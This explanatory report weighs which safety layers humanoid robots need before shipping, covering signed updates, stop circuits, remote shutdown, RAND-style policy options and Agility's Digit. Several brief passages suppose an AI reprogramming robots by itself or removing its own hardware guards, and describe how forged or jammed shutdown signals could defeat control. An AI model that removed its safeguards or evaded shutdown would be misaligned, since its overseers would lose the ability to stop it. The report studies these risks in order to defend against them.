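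The planned specification sorts AI by its role in the safety system, not by how many tasks it can do. A towel-folding model and an AGI behind the same safety PLC would fall into the same group. This grouping is reasonable for setting a speed limit, but less helpful for deciding how much of a hazard analysis to repeat when one replaces the other. Reichwein says he would soften his view if the coming standard for balancing robots required a new assessment whenever a model moves to a different body. A similar rule could apply when a robot receives a much more general model.

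The Machinery Regulation's definitions don't mention a jump in a robot's capability when its AI is replaced, but the European Commission can respond to one by adding a category of machinery to the list that requires outside assessment. The category must pose a serious risk, and existing methods of assessing that risk must be uncertain. General-purpose robots could meet both conditions. The Commission would add them through a delegated act, after consulting experts and gathering accident data, which is still scarce for humanoids.

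## Why designers say safety layers must be settled before robots ship

A regulator can order a new assessment when a robot receives a new AI, but the robot will still have the same motors, brakes and wiring. If it needs another part to run the new AI safely, someone has to fit that part or take the robot out of use. Some robot designers and policy researchers therefore want manufacturers to settle the main safety layers before the first robot ships, even though nobody knows what AI it will eventually run.

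### The argument from hardware lifetime

The argument has four steps:

1. A robot's body stays in use for years.
2. Its AI can change overnight.
3. Some protections exist only in hardware, so an update can't add them.
4. A robot sold with a narrow AI may therefore later run a general one without the protections that a general one needs.

Nobody yet knows how long a humanoid robot lasts, because the first to enter permanent commercial service, Agility's, did so only in 2024, according to InfoCity. Prices give a rough indication of how long buyers expect to keep one. Digit 5 costs about $200,000 to buy or $8,500 a month to lease, so the lease payments reach the purchase price after about two years. Unless the lease includes expensive extras, buying makes sense mainly for customers who plan to keep the robot longer than that. A manufacturer that replaced the robot's AI model every month would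 install 24 models in those two years.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) also describes companies pairing reusable robot platforms with increasingly general AI. It acknowledges that there is still little data on the deployment of such robots.

The last step of the argument assumes that the new AI can run on the old robot's computer or reach it over a network, and that somebody installs it. A careful manufacturer could keep a general model off any robot that wasn't built for one. This works only while the manufacturer controls what its robots run, which depends largely on how well they reject other people's software.

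### What an update can change

The table separates what software can do after the sale from what requires new parts.

| Design decision | What software can change later | What needs new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque and speed | Lower the limits, or raise them as far as the motors allow | A weaker motor, different gears or a limiter that software can't override |
| Sensors | Interpret existing signals better, for example to recognise children | Detecting gas without a gas sensor, or people in a blind spot |
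| Brakes | When they engage, and how the motors slow the joint first | Holding a joint without power if it has no brake |
| Separate stop circuit | When the AI asks for a stop | Independent sensors, wiring and a processor that can cut the motors |
| Onboard computing power | Run a smaller or more efficient model | A faster computer, or an isolated processor for safety |
| Radio links | Turn a link off, or encrypt it if the chip is fast enough | Removing the radio for good, or adding a receiver for stop signals |
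| Update authentication | Replace keys and tighten the rules, if the original lock is sound | A chip that stores keys and checks software where no update can alter it |

A software update can lower a robot's speed limit in minutes, but a later update can raise it again unless the motor is too weak to go faster. Update authentication determines who can make such changes. The manufacturer uses a secret key to give each update a signature that nobody without the key could create. When the robot starts, a small program uses a matching public key stored on the robot to check the signature before it lets the new software run. If an intruder can overwrite that program or the public key, the robot may accept the intruder's updates as genuine from then on. Both therefore belong in memory that ordinary software cannot change.

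Updates to the AI and the safety controller should also be signed with different keys, so that somebody who steals the AI's key can install a new model but can't raise the robot's speed limit. A signature proves only who approved an update, so it doesn't protect against an unsafe model that the manufacturer has approved.

### Who argues for early decisions

Sinha and colleagues call it a misconception that developers can deal with safety after they have built a capable robot. They want safety to guide every stage of development, from the training data to the robot's body. They argue that hardware "sets the ceiling" for software safety. A robot that cannot smell spoiled milk is limited by its sensors, but the body also limits what a robot can do about a hazard it has detected. If the controller makes a mistake, a soft arm will do less damage than a rigid one.

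They also suggest moving some security into hardware. An attacker could edit a warning sign out of a camera image before it reaches the AI, so a future camera might mark its images so that tampering can be detected. Other sensors could detect when someone opens the robot's casing.

The point about the ceiling is hard to dispute, but a manufacturer can't work out from it how high the ceiling should be. Sinha and colleagues present sensors for touch, sound, smell and taste as research opportunities, but a laundry robot with all of them might cost too much to sell.

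Vermeer and colleagues argue that robot designs, standards and architectures are still relatively easy and cheap to change because the field is young. In many older machines, by contrast, engineers added network connections to control systems that weren't designed for them. As robots spread, companies' practices and users' expectations will become harder to change. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want changes to begin before a catastrophe or a near miss.

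They don't estimate the effect of a delay, but shipment forecasts suggest its scale. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). If shipments grew at a steady rate between those years, the total shipped from 2026 onward would reach about 160,000 by the end of 2027 and 630,000 by the end of 2029. If a protective part became standard in 2030 instead of 2028, about 470,000 more robots would ship without it.

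Even counts of past shipments differ. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain than these counts. Fast growth also weakens the case for rushing a standard, because under the forecast companies would ship 500,000 robots in 2030 alone, compared with about 630,000 in the four years before. If that growth continued, a good standard that arrived in 2030 would cover most of the robots in use by the end of 2031.

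Carole Franklin advised humanoid companies to design their safety architecture and certification strategy together from the start of development, according to ZDNet Korea. Her reason is mainly commercial, and it is a good one whether or not AGI ever arrives. A company that builds to a shared international standard can enter several countries without redesigning its robot for each.

Her advice is hard to follow until the standard for balancing robots exists. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported in September that the draft was still in committee review and that 89 countries would then vote on it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first full review might not happen until 2033.

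Companies that sell safety products make stronger claims. Andrew Singletary, chief executive of the safety software company 3Laws, writes in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) that adding safety later is "exponentially more complex" than building it in. He gives no figures, but his explanation of why companies delay is plausible. He says young companies concentrate on demonstrations that impress investors and leave safety for later.

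But in one of his own examples, the software was added to an existing machine. In 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School put 3Laws' software on the X-62A, a test aircraft, where it kept pilots within limits on altitude and acceleration. Adding software later can work well if the machine already has suitable sensors and controls.

### How Digit gained its safety equipment

Digit's development shows that one company did not foresee all the safety equipment its robot would need. Agility Robotics writes that by the third generation, a remote emergency stop was the robot's only functional safety equipment. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, which caused falls when communication failed. After more field experience, they put a safety programmable logic controller (PLC) on board, added the controlled stop and gave customers' staff a pendant to intervene with. This still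 wasn't enough to protect people nearby, so Digit stayed behind barriers.

This history supports the case for learning from deployment. If a regulator had required the external controller as soon as Agility thought of it, every manufacturer would have had to install a device that could make its robots fall. In a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says the company designed and built Digit 5 around customers' needs "through operational deployments".

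But the lessons also led to new hardware. Agility is introducing work without barriers on a new robot, Digit 5, which has different sensors, legs and computing equipment. TecnoAndroid quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, as saying the NVIDIA computer is part of the safety case the company is preparing, so replacing it later would probably mean redoing some of that work. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, customers will get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

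Agility could learn this way because it had few robots and kept people away from them. The company operates at nine customer sites. A manufacturer with 100,000 robots in family homes would have to make each hardware fix on all 100,000, and the families would have no barriers to protect them in the meantime.

Field experience also mostly reveals frequent faults. Even if Digit's 65,000 working hours had included no dangerous events, they would show with 95% confidence only that such events happen no more than about once every 22,000 hours. They also wouldn't reveal an intruder who was waiting for the fleet to grow.

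Digit's history is therefore best read as support for small, fenced trials before a design goes on general sale. Agility plans to move from industry to retail and healthcare, and eventually to homes. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says in Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots* that safety "has to be built into the robot", which is compatible with using trials to find out what to build in. Other companies could avoid the same mistakes if manufacturers shared information about their failures. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standardised incident reporting for this reason, along with certification procedures for hardware and software.

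### What RAND would restrict

Vermeer and colleagues list nine example policies for mobile robots and a general principle for designing them. They stress that each policy involves trade-offs, and they want most restrictions to depend on where a robot works. For example, they would place few restrictions on a robot vacuum in a home but ban it from a military command centre.

The most sweeping policy would keep AGI out of the software that controls robots. Robots would instead navigate and do their particular task using narrow AI, which an AGI could help create. A controller that can only mop floors would be little help in planning an attack on a refinery. But the ban would remove much of the versatility that makes general robots worth buying.

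People disagree about what counts as AGI, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by describing its model as narrow. The manufacturer could also run a general model in a data centre and have it send simple instructions to a narrow controller on the robot. Google DeepMind's robots already divide the work between a reasoning model and a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Depending on its wording, the ban might cover the model that moves the arm but not the one that decides what the arm should do.

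Another policy would allow updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent a stranger from loading software by radio and a faulty update from interrupting a robot that is carrying something. Vermeer and colleagues also expect it to keep updates regular. Manufacturers would have to build and secure the stations, and a robot away from its charger would wait longer for an urgent fix.

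A wire protects an update only over the last few metres of its route. If an intruder controls the manufacturer's server and signing key, the charging station will deliver the intruder's software. The wire might not slow the attack much either. Digit 5 works for up to 90 minutes on a charge, so an entire working fleet could receive a bad update within two hours.

Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to have a remote safe shutdown. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to await repair. Alt and colleagues warn that without a remote signal, shutting down a fleet could mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes. The signal requires a receiver in every robot and someone with the authority to send it.

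A safe shutdown is hard to guarantee if the robot's main controller is malfunctioning. A simple safety controller can make the robot kneel or cut its power, but it has no map of the house and no information about hazards such as a pan of hot oil. The more the shutdown routine has to do, the more it relies on the same kind of AI it is meant to shut down.

The general principle comes from cybersecurity, where engineers call it least functionality. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job needs, and its maker should have to justify anything extra. For example, a floor-cleaning robot would have no hands. This limits the damage the robot can do no matter who controls it, and it requires no predictions about AI.

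Velagapudi makes a commercial version of this argument, although his company builds humanoids. In The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025), he says, "Your dishwasher is a robot. It works great." The drawback of least functionality is that a household or factory needs several machines where one might have been enough.

The principle could fail gradually, as manufacturers find good reasons for each new capability. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), up from about 35 for its predecessor. It can reach 7.2 feet (2.2 m), up from 5.5. Its interchangeable grippers include a five-fingered hand. A regulator who considered these changes one at a time might reasonably approve them all.

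The remaining six policies are narrower:

| Policy | What it prevents | What it costs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI may not build or download robot controllers without direct human authorisation | An AI reprogramming robots by itself | Slower development | Reviewers approve software they don't understand |
| Robots receive radio signals only from authorised sources | Hijacking by a stranger's transmitter | Fewer online services | An intruder takes over an authorised source |
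| Limits on speed, torque and range of motion | Hard knocks and crushed hands | Slower work, and some jobs become impossible | An update changes the limit, or the harm needs little force |
| An encrypted radio channel for human controllers | A faulty robot that nobody can redirect | Staff and a reliable network | A stolen key gives full control |
| Receivers that obey keep-away signals | Drones flying into refineries | Transmitters at protected sites | A jammer blocks the signal, or a fake one keeps rescue robots away |
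| A beacon that announces location and status | Confusion about whether an approaching robot is safe | Less privacy for its owners | A hijacked robot announces that it is harmless |

### When one protection weakens another

Remote shutdown conflicts with keeping strangers out, because any robot that can receive a stop signal can also receive a forged one. US trains have had this problem for decades. A device at the rear of a train can receive a radio command to apply the brakes. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the link has no encryption or authentication. Neil Smith, one of the researchers who found the flaw, says the equipment for an attack would cost less than $500.

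The US cybersecurity agency CISA explains in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* that the link relies on a checksum. A checksum can reveal that noise has damaged a message, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid one for a forgery. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knows of no such attack, and one of its officials told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to rail lines and deep knowledge of the protocol. But in Poland in 2023, hackers disrupted 20 trains by broadcasting stop commands over an unencrypted frequency.

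Authentication would block forged commands but not jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the real signal. The designer must therefore decide what a robot does when it loses contact. If it stops, anyone with a jammer can halt it, even on a staircase or while it is holding a pan of hot oil near a toddler. If it carries on, an attacker can block the shutdown command.

A narrower channel would reduce the damage from a stolen key. The receiver could accept only a command to stop safely and pass it directly to the safety controller. An intruder could then halt the robots but not steer them. Halting them could still hurt people if thousands of care robots stopped while lifting someone. But the channel that Vermeer and colleagues propose for human controllers is more dangerous because it carries commands to move.

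Limiting the onboard computer causes a similar conflict. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a robot without enough computing power to run a large AGI model is less useful to an attacker. But according to Sinha and colleagues, many robot models are already too large to run fully on the robot, so they rely on cloud services. An attacker who compromises that connection could intercept sensor data or send commands. A weaker computer may make a robot more dependent on its wireless connection. It could also rule out useful protections. Digit 5, for example, needs its NVIDIA computer to detect people.

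### Objections to deciding early

Nobody knows what protections an AGI controller will need. Alt and colleagues call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and say that researchers don't yet know all the questions to ask. They also worry that robots with access to their own hardware could remove their guards, in which case a separate stop circuit might not be enough. This uncertainty is a good reason to leave some sensor choices until later, but a weaker reason to delay limits on motor strength, which work whatever the AI is trying to do.

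Designers can also leave room for later changes. Digit 5's grippers attach to a standard mounting plate, so a customer can replace them without replacing the arms. A robot could have similar mounts, spare power and spare connectors for safety sensors that don't exist yet. The connectors would add some cost and give anyone tampering with the robot another place to plug something in.

Early rules may also lock in a bad design. This happened with the train link, where many manufacturers had to follow the same insecure protocol and none could fix it alone. A researcher first reported the flaw in 2005. About 70,000 devices now need upgrading, and SecurityWeek reported that the work would begin in 2026. Part of the 20-year delay came from a dispute about how serious the flaw was, rather than from technical difficulty.

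The train link supports both sides, since it shows the danger of settling on the wrong design and the difficulty of replacing it. A sensible compromise is to specify the result and let manufacturers choose the device. For example, a rule could require a robot to reach a stable position without any outside message. That rule would have allowed Digit's onboard controller but not the external one. *Embodied AI* (2025) describes an "alarming policy vacuum" around the safety of such systems, but also warns that new policy could impede safety if it ignored existing frameworks.

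Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that limits make robots less useful, and they believe that few restrictions on combinations of capabilities, if any, would come without a meaningful economic cost. They suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of elder-care robots so that the robots don't pinch people while lifting them. But supporting a 70 kg resident takes about 690 N, far more than a robot limited to 150 N could provide. The designer could allow more force through a wide, padded sling than through the fingers, but only if they know the robot will have to lift people.

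Retrofits and recalls make early mistakes less permanent. Koetsier explains that FORT Robotics' equipment can give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide. Agility's fleet software can also connect to a factory's existing safety systems. Such additions work best in a building with trained staff and somebody responsible for the equipment. A family is much less likely to install cameras and a safety network for one robot.

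Recalls that require new parts are slow. If a technician can refit four robots a day, refitting 10,000 would take one technician 2,500 working days, or a team of 50 ten weeks. On the first night, the manufacturer could send an update that reduced every robot's speed until a technician arrived. This would protect people from many faults, but not from an intruder who already controlled the updates. Leasing makes recalls easier because the company still owns the robots and has a record of who has them.

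Vermeer and colleagues expect some companies to build forbidden robots and others to follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of machines. American regulators also have no authority over most humanoid makers unless they sell in the United States. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives the lowest recent estimate of China's share, and the highest is 97%.

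A country's rules can still protect its residents, because a robot has to be nearby to hurt someone. They can also influence foreign companies that want to sell robots there. Agility, an American company, expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark so that it can sell the robot in Europe. Franklin makes the same point about voluntary standards, which companies must follow in practice if customers or regulators demand certification.

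### Which choices depend on AGI

A simple calculation helps to separate the choices. Let c be the cost of fitting a part at the factory, r the cost of adding it later, and p the chance that the robot will need it during its service life. Fitting it early is cheaper on average if:

c < p × r

If a part costs $200 to fit at the factory and $2,000 to retrofit (both invented figures), fitting it at the factory is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 10%. The threshold is lower if people might get hurt before the retrofit arrives. If today's robots already need the part, that chance is close to 100%, and the decision doesn't depend on forecasts about AGI.

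Restrictions that make a robot less useful are harder to justify, because their cost continues every year. Suppose a weaker onboard computer costs the owner $2,000 a year in lost work for five years, or $10,000 in total. If it only protects against a hijacked AGI, and there is a 10% chance that such an AI will exist while the robot is in use, then to break even the restriction would have to prevent an average of $100,000 in harm per robot if the AI does exist. A government worried about a catastrophe might accept the expense, but a buyer probably wouldn't.

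| Choice | Value with present AI | Does the case depend on AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stop circuit | Protects people from software bugs and bad decisions | No |
| Signed updates, with different keys for the AI and the safety controller | Keeps out intruders' software | No |
| Motors no stronger than the job requires | Makes collisions less harmful | No, if the job is known |
| Mounts and connectors for future sensors | Makes repairs and upgrades easier | Partly, because a general AI may create new hazards |
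| Stop-only radio receiver | Lets an operator halt a faulty fleet | No for large fleets, but the case is weaker for a single home robot |
| Too little onboard computing power for a large model | Saves money and battery power | Mostly |
| Ban on AGI in robot controllers | None if no current system counts as AGI | Yes |

The safety features that are hardest to add later, such as the separate stop circuit and the chip that checks updates, are among the choices that depend least on AGI. A government can wait longer to decide whether to ban AGI from robot controllers, because it can pass a ban after the robots have shipped. But enforcing the ban on robots already in homes would depend on the update lock installed at the factory.
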